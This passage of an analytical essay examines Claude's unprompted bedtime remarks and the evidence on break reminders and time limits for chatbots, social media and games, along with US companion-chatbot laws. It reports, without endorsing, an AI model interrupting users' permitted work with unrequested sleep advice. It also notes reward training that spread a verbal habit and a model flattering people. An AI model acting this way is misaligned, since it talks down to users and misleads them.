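Hundreds of complaints don't show how common the habit was. If Claude made a bedtime remark in one conversation in 10,000, five million conversations would contain 500 such remarks.

### Possible explanations

Many users suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude to look after them, and there is some basis for this. Anthropic wrote in Claude's constitution, in lines that IBM quotes, that the model should pay attention to users' wellbeing and avoid fostering "excessive engagement" that isn't in their interest. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to teach Claude how to handle sensitive conversations, rewarding answers it considers appropriate based partly on people's feedback and partly on its own idea of Claude's character. If the people giving feedback prefer replies that acknowledge a user's exhaustion,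 training will strengthen the habit of mentioning rest. Claude may then also mention rest to users who aren't tired, such as someone fixing code in the morning.

ChatGPT had developed a verbal habit in roughly this way a few months earlier. According to Exame, it began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. OpenAI traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training reward had favoured metaphors about fantasy creatures. The habit also appeared in answers to users who had never chosen that personality. So a reward for one style can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, although this doesn't show that the same thing happened to Claude.

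Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks a deliberate wellbeing feature is unlikely, because Claude doesn't receive information about how much a person uses it. That is a good argument against a hidden timer but a weaker one against a trained habit, because Claude can see how long the current conversation is and whether the user has mentioned being tired. With a trained habit, Claude would be guessing the hour from these clues, which fits the mistakes in the morning.

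Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineering professor who also runs a robotics software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may be repeating phrases from its training data, which is full of writing about people needing sleep. This probably explains the wording. But other chatbots are trained on similar text, and a developer claims in the blog post *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained* that Claude is the only major model that interrupts debugging sessions to suggest going to bed. If so, something in Claude's own training must make it use these phrases more often than other models do.

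Leo Derikiants, who co-founded a small AI research lab, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its model, might be influencing Claude. The blog post reports the remarks from three models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and through the programming interface, where developers write their own instructions. Anthropic's instructions for its own app wouldn't explain those cases. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, so outsiders could check whether one told Claude to send people to bed.

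Derikiants also suggested that as the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) fills up, the model may start to produce phrases that wrap up a conversation, such as "good night". IBM quotes a Reddit user with a similar theory, that Claude realises a bloated chat will lead to mistakes and is too polite to say so.

Two entries in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) make this theory less likely. Since November 2025, the Claude apps have summarised earlier messages when a chat approaches the limit, so a nearly full window no longer has to end the conversation. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that reportedly made the remarks, launched with a test version of a window that holds a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. That is far more than a person would type in an evening, though a coding session that loads many files can fill it faster. If the theory were right,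 the remarks should cluster just before Claude summarises a chat and become rarer afterwards. Anthropic could check this in its records, but neither Derikiants nor the Reddit user had such data.

The most cynical theory was that Anthropic wanted people to log off because it was short of computing power. The company does seem to have had a shortage. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in early April a product lead at Anthropic apologised to users who were reaching their limits sooner than expected. She blamed tighter limits at peak hours and sessions with the million-token window, which used up the limits faster. RTTNews adds that rising demand had contributed to several outages that year.

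Quiroz-Gutierrez rejects the theory because Anthropic had recently agreed to get much more computing capacity from SpaceX. This isn't very convincing, since the deal was new and users had been reporting the remarks for months. Other objections are stronger. As with ChatGPT's reminders, usage limits would save far more computing, and Anthropic already had them. If a user argues with a bedtime remark, Claude even has to generate an extra reply. Customers who use the programming interface generally pay for what they use, so sending them to bed would lose Anthropic revenue. And if demand is lower at night, someone who stops at 1 a.m. and resumes at 9 a.m. has moved their work to a busier time.

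These facts best fit the explanation that Claude's wellbeing training generalized too broadly and that Claude picked up the wording from ordinary text. This is speculation, as are the other explanations.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has made the promised fix. Since McAllister's post, it has released several models, including Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic hasn't mentioned the bedtime remarks in its release notes up to 12 November 2026, but the notes mostly cover launches and new features and seldom describe how a model talks. Running the same long conversations through the old and new models would show whether the remarks have stopped.

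According to the blog post, developers can address this themselves by instructing Claude not to comment on the user's sleep, energy or wellbeing. This reportedly works, but it might also stop Claude from commenting when someone hasn't slept for two days.

### What an accident shows about motive

By McAllister's account, Claude's bedtime remarks were unintended, so it would have been a mistake to take them as strong evidence of the company's good intentions. An outsider in April could have done so because Claude was telling paying customers to leave in the middle of their work, which looks like a risk only a company that cared about them would take. The separating condition in the first section compares what two developers gain and lose by choosing a feature, so it doesn't apply to a trait neither chose.

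The accident might still be slight evidence that Anthropic cares about its users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it happens to 10% of companies that care about their users and to 5% of companies that don't, because the first group does more wellbeing training. Someone who started with even odds that Anthropic cares would move to two to one. But a company that cares only about its image also has reason to make its chatbot sound caring. If the accident is equally likely at both kinds of company, the odds stay even.

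A company's actions after it notices a trait are better evidence, because by then it has a choice. For instance, before OpenAI released the HH version of GPT-4o, its staff had noticed that the model flattered people.

Telling people to go to sleep at 8:30 a.m. is a mistake that even a developer with no interest in revenue would want to fix, though Anthropic's wish to remove the bedtime remarks could look like an attempt to keep customers from leaving. Many users were adults at work who hadn't asked for advice about sleep, and some of those awake at 3 a.m. work nights. McAllister complained about coddling and bad timing, but said the advice was useful when it was right.

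How Anthropic fixes the habit would be more informative than "hoping to fix it", which is compatible with at least two approaches. If, for example, 30 of every 100 remarks reach tired people late at night and the other 70 are wrong, Anthropic could train Claude to stop making all 100. It could instead tell Claude the user's local time and train it to mention rest only when someone seems exhausted, which would keep most of the 30. The second approach takes more work and would suggest that Anthropic valued what the remarks did for people.

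There is some reason to keep Claude's good bedtime remarks. Drexel researchers who studied teenagers' posts about Character.AI preferred suggestions within the conversation to blunt notifications, and Claude made its remarks within the conversation.

### The reminders of July 2026

On 9 July 2026, Anthropic announced break reminders and quiet hours, whose timing users choose, and Reflect, a recap of the user's activity. The post, *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*, doesn't mention the bedtime remarks.

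Users can set a break reminder to appear after they have spent a chosen amount of time with Claude in a day, according to Anthropic's help page *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. When it appears, they can stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. Engadget's *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard* lists choices including 15, 30 and 45 minutes and longer intervals of a few hours. Users set the reminders on the web or in the desktop app, and the reminders also work on phones.

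Counting time over a whole day includes repeated short sessions that a session timer misses. Someone who chats for 25 minutes of every hour would never trigger ChatGPT's reminder for teenagers, but would reach a 45-minute limit on Claude during the second hour.

To set quiet hours, the user picks days of the week and a start and end time. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they set the time aside, with a "Continue" button. Anthropic doesn't explain whether quiet hours interrupt a chat that is already under way. ChatGPT's feature of the same name blocks a teenager's account, whereas Anthropic stresses that neither of its tools is "a hard lock". A person absorbed in a conversation at 1 a.m. can press "Continue" in a second, but overruling their own earlier decision may be harder than ignoring a chatbot that keeps getting the time wrong.

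The tools are in beta on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and do nothing until somebody sets them. (The next section covers how many people use optional tools of this kind.)

The reminders probably cost Anthropic close to nothing. If 2% of users set one and each cut their use by 10%, total use would fall by about 0.2%, assuming they had been using Claude as much as the average user. Subscribers would pay the same fee. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions and has chosen not to put advertising in Claude, so it loses no advertising revenue when people leave early. Lower use would also save some computing power in a year when Anthropic had been rationing it. L, as defined in the first section, could well be negative, so the reminders are weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, however useful they are to the people who set them.

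### Anthropic's reasons and its advisers

Anthropic said users it interviewed wanted to understand how AI should fit into their lives, including how often to use it and when to leave a task to a person. Ryn Linthicum, the company's head of wellbeing policy, said in Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* that the idea came from an internal study in which people expressed optimism and anxiety about AI. Linthicum said the aim was to help people meet their goals more efficiently "and hopefully get off of Claude".

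Anthropic worked on the tool and on how it treats sensitive topics with the MIT Media Lab's Advancing Humans with AI programme, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, and the Family Online Safety Institute. Their involvement suggests that the company took some care. But Anthropic doesn't say in its post what they recommended or whether it followed their advice, so their involvement shouldn't be taken as an endorsement of the result.

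Linthicum also explained why Reflect didn't show how long people had spent with Claude. Anthropic hadn't been tracking that figure, partly because the product team "didn't want to maximize" it. Teams tend to improve the numbers they can see, and a team that doesn't measure time spent can't easily set a target for it. Outsiders have only Linthicum's word for this, though, and the team could still pursue growth through figures such as daily users or retention. Anthropic also now has to measure some usage time, because a reminder that appears after 45 minutes requires the software to count minutes.

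Anthropic promised in July that a view of time spent would arrive "soon". Engadget's guide, written shortly after the launch, described a "Time spent" tab marked "coming soon". The release notes to 12 November have no entry announcing the view, and Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the help page for Reflect, lists only the user's most active day, peak hour and number of conversations. The view had probably not arrived by then, though release notes don't always include small additions. Without it, people have to choose a daily limit before they know how much they use Claude. Someone who guesses one hour but actually spends three may set a reminder that goes off so early each day that they learn to dismiss it.

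### Does Reflect help people leave or stay?

Reflect also contains a written summary of the user's month with Claude and the share of conversations on each topic. It occasionally displays questions, such as what the user would like to keep doing without Claude even if Claude could do it faster. Another part assesses how skilfully the user works with Claude and suggests improvements. For example, if someone keeps explaining the same background, it may recommend a Project, which stores that background for later chats.

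Journalists disagreed about Reflect's purpose. *Say hello to Claude Wrapped* (2026), a page on the news tracker PULSE, lists the launch coverage. Engadget's headline presented Reflect as a way to log off, while TechCrunch's said it was "quietly selling you on AI". The page takes its title from The Verge's article, which compared Reflect to Spotify Wrapped, the music service's yearly summary of each user's listening.

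TechCrunch argued that a list of everything Claude has done for someone makes it seem indispensable, and that moving their work into Projects makes it harder to switch to a rival, according to The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much*. TechCrunch compared Reflect to Gmail Meter, a 2012 tool whose statistics also reminded people how much they relied on Gmail.

The argument about switching is the stronger half. If a user moves the background for ten recurring tasks into Projects and saves five minutes a week on each, they spend 50 minutes less with Claude every week, as Linthicum hoped. But they would have to set up all ten tasks again if they moved to another chatbot. Engagement falls while retention probably rises, which suits a company that relies on subscriptions. Promoting the product can also serve the user. Engadget's reviewer followed a suggestion to build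 a fact-checking template and found it helpful.

According to The Next Web, The Verge pointed out that Reflect asks people what they want to do without Claude and then offers to discuss the answer with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* describes the same irony. Although one short conversation about cutting down is hardly a problem if it works, a person who already talks to Claude too much might be better off discussing it with a friend, and the offer makes it a little easier not to.

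The recap may also be least informative for the people with the most reason to worry. Anthropic keeps distress-related topics out of the lead and never gives counts or percentages for them, though it may show support resources alongside. This is considerate, since few people want to read that 60% of their month was about loneliness, but seeing that figure might lead someone to call a friend.

The recap also leaves out Claude Code, a gap that affects some of the people Claude had been telling to go to sleep in the spring. A programmer who works in Claude Code until 3 a.m. every night could open Reflect and see little activity for the month.

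## How much break prompts reduce use in measured trials

Nobody seems to have published a trial of a break reminder or a time cap in a chatbot. The closest work from 2026 concerns frictions, which are features that deliberately slow users down. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier examples. One holds back the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds so that people can form their own view, and another reveals AI-written code line by line as the user reasons about the next step. These designs make people think before they accept an answer, but they don't limit how long someone can chat.

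The best available evidence therefore comes from social networks, gambling sites and games, which have used reminders and limits for years on people who also tend to stay longer than they meant to. The figures come from academic studies and lawsuits. In the lawsuits, state lawyers chose which documents to quote, and the companies dispute what the documents mean.

### Instagram's Take a Break

Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021. It suggests a ten-minute pause once someone has been scrolling for a set time, and until September 2024 teenagers got it only if they switched it on. In August 2026 four states took Meta, Instagram's owner, to trial in Oakland, California, accusing the company of designing its apps to hook young people and of misleading the public about the risks. The states used the feature's low take-up as evidence.

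An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's Take a Break tool, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, testified that two or three in every 1,000 regular teenage users used it, MLex (2026) reported. His team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenagers had switched the tool on and then taken the break, and a later review put the figure at 0.2%, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

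These numbers probably differ because some count teenagers who had the reminder on and others count those who acted on it. If 1.8% had it on and 0.165% took a break, only about one in eleven teenagers who turned on the reminder followed it. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different dates.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a 2021 blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. That is compatible with a take-up of 1.8%, at which 18 of every 1,000 teenagers would switch the reminder on and about 17 would keep it. But a parent who saw only the 90% figure could easily have thought the feature was popular. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used it.

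Mosseri responded that Instagram went ahead with the tool even though "most teens didn't want it," The Jerusalem Post reported. He also said that the pop-ups had helped less than the company hoped, and objected to the focus on one feature out of many. Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out that even the lowest percentages amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. When Stekloff asked whether the company's communication about the tool had been a sham, Volichenko said it was accurate but complained that the goal hadn't been ambitious enough.

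The testimony about defaults bears more directly on how much a reminder reduces use. Volichenko's team wanted Instagram to turn on Take a Break by default for teenagers, then narrowed the proposal to 13-year-olds who had just joined, but leadership still refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he told the jury (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Those metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. So managers feared that a default reminder would noticeably reduce use, although this is one former employee's account, and Meta apparently never ran the default long enough at that stage to find out.

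Meta made the reminder a default for teenagers in late 2024, about a year after the states sued. In 2025 it said that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds kept the default restrictions on their accounts. The jump from about 2% to 97% may overstate the effect of defaults, because under-16s need a parent's consent to turn the restrictions off, and some may have wanted to but couldn't. Teenagers who kept the reminder on could still swipe the notification away, as PBS noted, and the 97% figure doesn't measure how many did.

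Meta settled within days of Mosseri's testimony, so no verdict tested this evidence. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the judge approved a $17.1 billion agreement with 29 states. Meta says the agreement gives under-18s in participating states a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission, and blocks their use between midnight and 6 a.m. These restrictions are much stronger than Take a Break. Figures for teenagers' use before and after they start would help anyone designing limits for chatbots.

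### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily screen time limit for minors. It works as a prompt, because users can easily get past it or disable it. Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and its complaint quoted internal documents the state had meant to black out. Kentucky Public Radio found it could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it, and a judge then sealed the complaint.

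In a TikTok experiment described in the complaint, teenagers' average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to about 107 with the prompt, a drop of 1.4%. The press reports don't give the sample size or margin of error. The average may also include teenagers who stopped before 60 minutes and never saw the prompt. If 60% saw it, for example, the drop among them would be 2.5 minutes.

According to the complaint, TikTok judged the feature by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that an executive approved the feature on condition that it had minimal impact on TikTok's core metrics, and that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%.

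The 10% threshold can also be read slightly more favourably to TikTok, because the company was apparently willing to lose more use than it did. A 10% cut would have been almost 11 minutes a day, seven times the drop the experiment found. Kentucky's lawyers used this gap against TikTok. In a passage quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024), they wrote that the decrease was far smaller than the company had expected and approved as acceptable, and that TikTok still didn't redesign the tool.

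*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that a TikTok project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok shows videos that encourage people to take a break. An executive called these useful as a talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

TikTok spokesperson Alex Haurek said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He also said TikTok had voluntarily introduced default screen time limits and other protections. His statement didn't include a different figure for the experiment. A measured change of 1.5 minutes is harder to take out of context than a remark in a chat, though the quotations may well be unrepresentative, since Kentucky had an incentive to pick the most damaging ones.

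### Limits, pauses and pop-ups in academic studies

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a much larger test of limits that people set for themselves. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on individual apps. A new limit took effect the next day, so participants couldn't raise a limit on the day they hit it. Some participants who hit their limit could snooze it, either immediately or after a wait, and others couldn't snooze it.

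Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers than people without it, a reduction of 16%. The average includes people who had the tool but set no limits. But everyone had volunteered for a study of their phone use, so they were probably more eager to cut down than a typical teenager on Instagram.

In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied a pause before app use. When someone taps an app they have chosen to restrict, one sec makes them wait and take a breath, shows how often they have recently tried to open the app, and asks whether they still want to. The researchers followed 280 users for six weeks. Users backed out after the pause in 36% of attempts, and by the sixth week they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first.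 If both figures held at once, app openings would fall by about 60% (1 − 0.64 × 0.63).

This is by far the largest effect in this group of studies, but the field study had no control group, and its participants were using an app designed to reduce phone use, so some might have cut down anyway. The researchers also ran an online experiment with 500 people to test the parts of the intervention separately. Offering people a way to back out was the most effective part, while a message asking them to reflect did little.

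*Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) tested something closer to a chatbot's break reminder. An online casino began showing a pop-up to people who had played 1,000 slot games in a row, telling them how many games they had played and asking whether they wanted to continue. The study compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it.

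Five sessions ended at the thousandth game before the pop-up was introduced, and 45 did afterwards. Despite this ninefold increase, about 99% of the players who saw the message kept playing. People who have just played 1,000 games are presumably among the hardest to interrupt, and they may have money to win back. Someone in the second hour of a chat with a fictional character has no losses to recover but may be just as absorbed.

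### China's limits for young gamers

In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. A compulsory cap ought to reduce play more than a pop-up does. Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested whether the limits reduced heavy play in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using more than 7 billion hours of play recorded by Unity, whose software many game developers use.

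The researchers found no fall in heavy gaming. Heavy play on an account was 1.14 times as likely in a given week after the rules as before (95% confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). They had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or halving as practically meaningful, so they don't interpret this as a real increase. A separate analysis of the stricter 2021 rules gave similar results.

The study's main weakness is that its data don't identify players under 18. If minors made up 20% of heavy players and the rules halved their number, heavy play would fall by only 10% overall, and a modest rise among adults could cancel out the drop. The study also covers only games that report data to Unity, and companies that didn't enforce the rules may be overrepresented there. It is therefore weak evidence that an enforced cap has no effect on the children it reaches. It does suggest that a legal limit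 may not reach many children, since they can use an adult's account or switch to a game that doesn't check ages.

### What makes a prompt strong or weak

The studies differ too much for their effect sizes to be compared directly. TikTok gave its prompt to teenagers who hadn't asked for it, while everyone who used the one sec app had sought help. None of the studies tested both designs on the same kind of user, which a fair comparison would require. They still offer some guidance about which design features matter.

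A tool's total effect depends heavily on whether it is on by default. Suppose all users spend the same amount of time on a service. If 1.8% of them switch on a limit and cut their use by 16%, as in *Digital Addiction*, total use falls by 0.3%. A default prompt as weak as TikTok's would reduce it by 1.4%, almost five times as much. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who testified for the states, compared Take a Break to an airbag that drivers have to switch on every time they get into the car.

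(The opt-in tool may still do more good per minute saved, because it goes to people who want it. Eighteen people who each get 16 minutes of their evening back may value that more than 1,000 people value a minute and a half.)

Claude's break reminders are opt-in, so few people will probably use them, judging by Instagram's figures. ChatGPT's are on by default, which gives them more reach than Instagram's Take a Break had in its first three years, though only among people with long sessions.

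A prompt before use probably works better than one during it. Someone who has just picked up their phone isn't absorbed in anything yet, and often can't say why they picked it up. Someone who sees a reminder 90 minutes into a session has already decided many times to continue. The chatbot feature most like one sec is Claude's quiet hours reminder, which appears when the user opens the app.

A prompt's effect also depends on how easily people can get past it and how easily they can leave. In the one sec experiment, the option to leave was the most effective part. ChatGPT's pop-up has no button that closes the chat, though adding one would take OpenAI almost no work.

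Binding limits are in principle stronger than break prompts, and the tool in *Digital Addiction* suggests that people will accept limits they set for themselves in advance. Limits set by someone else are difficult to enforce, as they were for Character.AI.

*Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2018) is a study of HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on chosen websites. Each intervention became less effective over time as people learned to ignore it. Rotating between different interventions reduced time on the websites more, but led more people to uninstall the extension. Explaining the rotation to users halved this attrition. A chatbot company that showed the same "Just checking in" box every evening should expect its effect to fade, and would face a similar trade-off between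 reducing use and losing users if it tried to make the box harder to ignore.

Better wording can help a little. Auer and Griffiths (2015) compared the casino's plain pop-up with a version that also told players how unusual it was to play 1,000 games and mentioned common mistaken beliefs about gambling. The share of players who stopped was 0.67% with the plain pop-up and 1.39% with the new version.

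### What the effects would mean for 98 minutes a day

The table applies four of the effects to one person who chats for 98 minutes a day, the estimated average for Character.AI app users in 2024 discussed in an earlier section. The casino pop-up calculation assumes a single session with a prompt after 60 minutes, so the 1% who stop each chat for 38 minutes less. The one sec calculation assumes that minutes fall in proportion to app openings.

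| Source of the effect | Reduction | Minutes lost | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino pop-up | 0.4% | 0.4 | 97.6 |
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | 1.4% | 1.4 | 96.6 |
| Limits people set for themselves | 16% | 16 | 82 |
| A pause before opening | 60% | 59 | 39 |

The largest effect is about 150 times the smallest. A break reminder that appears during a chat, goes to people who didn't ask for it and closes with one click is most like those in the first two rows. If it works about as well, users would spend an average of about 0.4 to 1.4 fewer minutes per day, out of 98. Character.AI would hardly notice the change in its usage figures, and most users wouldn't notice it either.

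However, a small average effect can hide a worthwhile benefit to a few people. If one person in 100 goes to bed 38 minutes earlier, the mean moves by only 23 seconds. The reminder is useful and has very little downside if those who stop had mostly lost track of the time, but it does almost nothing if they were about to leave anyway.

### Could a reminder keep customers?

Shorter sessions needn't lower retention, since someone who cuts down from 98 minutes to 82 still counts as a daily user. Even a design that prevents whole visits may hardly affect the number of weekly or monthly users. Suppose a person tries to open a chatbot once a day, and a pause lets only 40% of those attempts through. They are active on 40% of days, but the chance that they stay away for all seven days of a week is 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3%, so they still count as a weekly user in 97% of weeks. A company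 that reports weekly users, as OpenAI does, would therefore see a much smaller drop in its reported figure than one that reports daily users.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also paid a random group of participants to use their phones less for three weeks. Those participants used the chosen apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. A prompt that greatly reduced use could therefore weaken the habit that brings people back, but one that saves 90 seconds a day probably couldn't.

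Reminders might also increase retention by preventing regret. Some teenagers in the Reddit posts about Character.AI had deleted the app because they couldn't control their use. Someone who had stopped at midnight instead of 3 a.m. might have felt less need to delete it.

In an invented example, a service has 1,000 subscribers who pay $9.99 a month. In a normal month 100 cancel, 20 of them because they feel they use the service too much. If a reminder persuades five of those 20 to stay and annoys two other people into leaving, 903 subscribers remain instead of 900. The company gains about $30 a month while people use its product less, so a reminder can pay for itself by preventing only a few cancellations by people who regret how much they use the service.

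At least one TikTok employee seems to have thought this too. According to Allyn and colleagues, the employee wrote in a chat message that the goal of the time limit tool was to "contribute to DAU [daily active users] and retention". The quotation doesn't show whether the tool did so. None of the academic studies above measured whether people who cut back on a service kept using it, so whether reminders raise or lower retention remains a guess.

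### Why chatbots may respond differently

A chatbot stops after each reply until the user writes again, whereas a video feed starts the next clip by itself and a slot machine is ready for another spin within seconds. A reminder shown after a reply therefore interrupts less than the same reminder in a feed, and might persuade more people to take a break. But people who only wanted an answer already leave at that point. Those still typing after an hour have passed up dozens of chances to stop, so they are more like the casino's players at their thousandth game.

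Some users are also attached to the chatbot's character. Namvarpour and colleagues write that competition, rewards and social approval often drive overuse of games and social media, whereas companion chatbots offer personal, reciprocal and emotionally absorbing exchanges. A reminder of the time may mean little to someone who sees ending the chat as leaving a friend.

People don't automatically become attached to companion chatbots, though. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, 40 of 65 word game players said they had kept playing, but only 14 of 65 chatbot users said they had kept chatting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this complicates the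 idea that AI companions are inherently addictive. But these participants had been told to chat, and break reminders are meant to help a different group, people who seek out a companion app and use it for 98 minutes a day.

Most people use chatbots far less than that. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a fuller report on the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found that participants' average daily use ranged from about one minute to just under 28 minutes. A reminder tied to long sessions would have reached few of them, so even a very effective one would barely have changed the group's average.

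Long sessions may also be the wrong thing to interrupt. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that people who considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots used them more often than others, but found no significant difference in session length. Stekloff got Volichenko to agree that a teenager who opens Instagram many times a day might have a problem and never see Take a Break. Even a reminder based on total daily use, like Claude's, might miss someone who asks a chatbot about every small decision for two minutes at a time.

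## Laws that require break reminders

When the law requires a break reminder, having one shows compliance but is very little evidence of motive. In the first section's model, a company that leaves out a compulsory reminder risks lawsuits and penalties. Avoiding those makes L, the net loss from the feature, negative, so both types of developer adopt it. Only what a company does beyond the legal requirement, or did before the requirement existed, can still be evidence of motive. For example, if the legal minimum would lose a company 0.1 in revenue and its actual reminder loses 0.3, the company chose to give up only the additional 0.2.

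### California's three-hour reminder

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes video game characters that talk only about the game, some voice-controlled speakers, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help.

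Character.AI clearly fits the definition. ChatGPT and Claude are harder to classify because their makers offer them as general assistants, but people also use them for company. There is a good argument that the definition covers both, since it is based on what a chatbot can do, and a bot that also comforts people isn't used "only" for work. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) warns that the line may not always be clear for chatbots with several purposes.

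Companies must show the reminder to users they know are minors. It must be on by default, appear at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, tell the user to take a break, and state that the chatbot is not human. Companies don't have to show adults a break reminder.

A teenager who chatted for 98 minutes a day, the 2024 estimate for the average Character.AI app user, would never see the three-hour break reminder, even if they did it all in one sitting. One who chatted for six hours in one sitting would see it twice. The law doesn't define a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether stopping for dinner restarts the three hours.

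Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Proving that a missing pop-up injured somebody would be hard, but adding one costs so little that few companies would risk leaving it out.

Lawmakers added the break reminder to California's SB 243 late in the process. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 3 July, describes a notice every three hours that the chatbot is artificial but doesn't mention breaks. That version would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the California Legislature describes a break reminder only for known minors. Lawmakers left the general rule against encouraging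 more use out of the final law.

OpenAI announced its own reminders on 4 August, a month after the July amendments. Lawmakers may have borrowed the idea from ChatGPT or Character.AI, though this is a guess based on the dates.

The pop-up OpenAI showed in ChatGPT in August 2025 wouldn't satisfy SB 243 for a known minor, because it doesn't say that ChatGPT is an AI. The 2026 reminders for teenagers do stress this, possibly to comply with the law. They also go beyond SB 243 by telling teenagers that they can reply later and by appearing after 90 minutes of activity.

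### Time caps from July 2027

California will replace this duty with a stronger one. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which includes Adam's Law. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), it removes SB 243's duties towards known minors and requires usage reminders and default time caps for children, set at one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Only a parent or guardian with a linked account can change the caps. The chatbot also mustn't discourage a child from taking breaks. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027.

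The two-hour daily limit matches the one Character.AI briefly set for teenagers before its ban. If the law covers ChatGPT, a teenager who chats without stopping will reach the one-hour cap half an hour before OpenAI's current reminder is due.

Adam's Law also addresses a weakness in SB 243, which requires the reminder only for users the company knows are minors and so gives companies a reason not to find out. From 2027, companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. A company that chose the second option would have to apply the children's cap to adults too, until it knew they weren't children. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

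### New York and other states

New York's companion law, *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires companies to tell users, both adults and minors, that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The law doesn't require a break reminder, and the notice doesn't have to mention time, rest or stopping.

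Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, published by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use". That heading is generous, since the notice interrupts people only for as long as they take to read it. The law took effect on 5 November 2025. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users have no right to sue under the law.

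Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026. From January, it prohibits a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, including flattery and claims to have emotions, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). These rules concern what the chatbot says and how it is designed more than how long a child talks to it.

Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws within a week of each other in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison Chart*. Oregon copied California's requirement to send minors a message every three hours, including the suggestion to take a break. Washington requires an hourly notice that the chatbot is an AI, but no suggestion of a break, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Oregon's requirement also applies when a company has reason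 to believe that a user is a minor, which makes it harder to avoid by not asking users' ages. Colorado's law, signed in May, requires companies to tell minors that they are talking to a machine and bans rewards that encourage use. The sponsors' summary of the law, EIN Presswire's *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (2026), doesn't mention break reminders.

### China's two-hour reminder

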